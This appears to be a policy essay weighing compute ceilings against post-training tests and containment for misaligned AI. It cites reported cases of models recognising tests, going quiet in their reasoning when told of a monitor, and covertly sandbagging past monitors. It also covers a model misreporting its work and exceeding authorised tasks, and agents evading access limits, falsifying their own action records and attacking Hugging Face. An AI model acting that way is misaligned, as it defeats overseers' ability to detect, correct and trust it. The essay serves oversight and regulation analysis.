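The next chance to detect misalignment comes after training, while few people use the model. Good tests at this stage would also permit selective limits on use. The developer could train the model and keep it under tight security until it passed. Governments would need the power to block release and internal use, but would have less need to cap training. However, in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes agents that were trying to get around limits on internet access during training runs in May 2026, two months before the attack. A test of the finished model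 would have come too late to catch those attempts.

If misalignment becomes visible only once a model is in operation, containment is essential. Someone has to find the model's copies and stop them, using tools that governments and companies built beforehand. In the worst case, nobody notices the misalignment until the model has done harm that leaves people unable to regain control. An off-switch can't prevent that harm, because nobody knows to press it in time. Only preventing the training run can, and the rule for doing so has to work without anyone detecting misalignment.

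A compute ceiling is such a rule. Inspectors still have to detect the training run, but they don't have to work out what the model would want. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) compares a ceiling to a speed limit, which applies whether or not anyone has spotted a danger. She likes safety checkpoints as an alternative because they delay a developer only until it shows that its model is safe. But she thinks that checkpoints work only if the tests are good, and that by the time a model reaches one, thieves could steal it or it could try to escape.

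Nobody can reliably forecast misalignment today. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict a model's capabilities, and its aims are probably harder to predict. OpenAI's report describes post-training as the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour, so a regulator who ruled on a run before pre-training would be judging the model before its developer had done the most relevant work.

### What a passed test is worth

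Suppose one in ten new models is misaligned, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the aligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and 20 of them pass. Of the 900 aligned models, 855 pass. A model that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being misaligned, or about 2.3%.

If misaligned models recognise half the tests and behave well in those, testing catches only 40 of the 100. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned then rises to 60 in 915, or 6.6%.

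| Share of tests the model recognises | Misaligned models caught, out of 100 | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned | Chance that a flagged model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.3% | 64% |
| Half | 40 | 6.6% | 47% |
| All | 0 | 10.5% | 0% |

In the last row, a pass slightly raises the probability that a model is misaligned, because only sound models fail. The right-hand column shows that if models recognise half the tests, a flagged model is more likely to be sound than misaligned. If a regulator blocked a model on that evidence alone, the company would have a fair complaint.

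A developer can run more tests. Three independent tests that each catch 40% of misaligned models would together miss about 22%, close to the original 20%, though they would also wrongly flag 14% of sound models. But the tests probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise similar ones.

Small risks also add up. If a regulator approves 20 models, each with a 2.3% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 37%. If each has a 6.6% chance, it is 74%. So even a regulator with quite good tests would want a way to contain deployed models.

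The same figures show roughly how many sound models a blanket limit would stop for each misaligned model that would otherwise go undetected. This assumes that people notice half of the misaligned models that pass the test, in time to stop them. If models never recognise the test, 10 of the 1,000 are misaligned and go undetected, so a limit that stopped all 1,000 runs would stop 90 sound models for each undetected misaligned one. If models recognise half the tests, 30 go undetected and the ratio falls to 30 to one. With no detection at all, it is nine to one. Whether 30 to one is too high depends on how much damage an undetected model could do, and people disagree about that far more than about the arithmetic.

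### GPT-6 Astra and its tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and in most of the company's tests it behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. A monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models hacking problems that were extremely difficult or impossible and planted a forbidden shortcut beside them. Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut 55% of the time, and Astra never did.

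Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

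That 50.6% is close to the half in the illustration, but it measures something slightly different. A model can write that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, or it can notice the test and write nothing.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement. In the coding simulation, Astra showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra's improvement was not only a response to being tested, but Astra may sometimes have recognised a test without writing that down. AISI found that without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

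Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, these results are weaker evidence of danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

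### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers also look for misalignment in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works on a problem. This has become less reliable with Astra. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted shortcut, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra, Astra wrote much less, and before some successful attacks it wrote nothing, although nobody had told it to avoid the monitor. A second monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

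Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to catch because the deliberate errors look like honest mistakes. OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. The monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. In the earlier illustration, if a test caught only 11% of misaligned models, a pass would lower the risk from 10% to just 9.4%.

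These experiments show what Astra can do when told to. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests of this kind, and Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Astra also seems unable to conceal long reasoning. When OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult maths problems while writing software, a monitor that could see everything detected the work every time. A misaligned plan that took a lot of thought would probably leave traces.

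Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, is a problem for any rule that depends on what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the compute ceiling according to test scores, so the ceiling would stay too high if models sandbagged. The compute used in a training run is easier to establish, because no model can change how many chip-hours its developer has already used.

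OpenAI has not yet explained why Astra controls its reasoning so much better, though it is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't responsible. The forum post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions OpenAI's related claim that the loss of monitorability has little or nothing to do with a new technique called recurrent depth. If the doubts are justified, regulators have a reason to care about how developers build a model as well as how much compute they use, since a design choice could remove one of the few ways of detecting misalignment. OpenAI has promised not to let monitorability deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it finds other ways to show that its models are aligned. A regulator could make such a promise a condition for approving the next training run.

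### A model that failed before release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the press reports do not identify.

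In this case, tests detected the problem after training but before release, and OpenAI changed its plans as a result. A ceiling on compute would have prevented the problem only by forbidding the model outright. The control that mattered was the ability to withhold a finished model, which OpenAI used voluntarily despite competitive pressure to release it.

The case also shows that forecasts based on earlier models can be wrong. Anyone who had extrapolated from Sol to Astra would have expected the next version to behave even better. It didn't, which may be partly due to a trade-off that Jain described. OpenAI wanted the model to be less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the company had to weigh persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

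Shelving the release does not delete the weights, though, so OpenAI still has to guard them. Jain also said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so a model that misses it might still do some work inside the company. The tests caught a model that failed them openly, but they don't show how many misaligned models, if any, have passed.

### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

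Detection in operation has a poor record so far. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, and they decide not to stop it |
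| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

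OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and about eight weeks after the first sighting. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts in hindsight that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its leaders in charge of incidents had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. Better sensors would not have fixed that, because someone would still have had to decide in advance that agents communicating without permission was enough to stop a test.

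METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that there was a lot to notice. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been interested mainly in how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, the kind of records most inference controls rely on. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its reviewers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the attack, so the timeline of the delay is based on the company's own account.

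Both sides can cite this incident. A compute ceiling low enough to forbid the research model behind most of the attack would have prevented it, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. But the attack was recoverable, and OpenAI could shut the models down once it knew. Even so, OpenAI owned the machines and wanted to stop the models, and it still took nine more days to find the last version still running. That delay would matter much more in a fast takeoff.

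OpenAI was much quicker in September. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during a training run got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Most of the delay came after the alert, so faster detection alone would not have helped much.

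The known delays probably understate how long detection takes, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. Another OpenAI model gained access to a database of Australia's health system, and Rai reports that the company was still reviewing what its newer models had done in testing and might find more incidents.

### Whether stronger models would give fewer warnings

Supporters of containment can point out that misaligned models have so far failed visibly, long before any of them could cause a catastrophe. If that continues, governments can wait for such failures and tighten controls in response. In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including training and tests. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that journalists who had dismissed talk of rogue AI as speculative changed their minds when a real company was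 hacked, and she called the attack a "warning shot". But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was not surprised that a very persistent model hacks when its developer removes the safeguards and tells it to hack, and he thinks the step from there to human extinction is very large.

Lambert's point limits what the attack shows about misalignment, since the agents were in a hacking test. But they had no permission to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that some agents joined in even though they recognised this was outside their task.

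A more capable misaligned model might, however, recognise more of its tests, reveal less in its reasoning and misbehave only when it expected to succeed. Failures would then become rarer as the danger grew, which from outside would look just like progress in alignment. Transformer raises the concern that Astra may already be behaving well to pass tests.

Today's models do not fit that description well. GPT-6.1 Astra still attacked forbidden targets in AISI's simulations. In one of OpenAI's experiments, which involved smuggling out confidential figures, Astra hid the figures more clumsily than Sol, an earlier model. If the worry were right, the later model should have failed less openly. These results suggest that visible failures have not yet stopped.

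But models' ability to conceal things is improving quickly. OpenAI measured how often each model could follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning, such as leaving out certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A government that plans to wait for visible failures is assuming that models with these skills won't use them against their developers. If they did, a year without visible failures would reassure officials but would be weak evidence that the models were safe.

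Better evidence would have to depend less on what a model chooses to do or write. OpenAI is considering monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Developers can also test a monitor by telling a model to misbehave and seeing whether the monitor detects it, as OpenAI did with sandbagging. A government could raise a compute ceiling only when monitors detected most of the models told to misbehave. But a model following such instructions may behave differently from one that became misaligned by itself, and nobody has a confirmed example of a capable, well-hidden misaligned model to test the monitors on.
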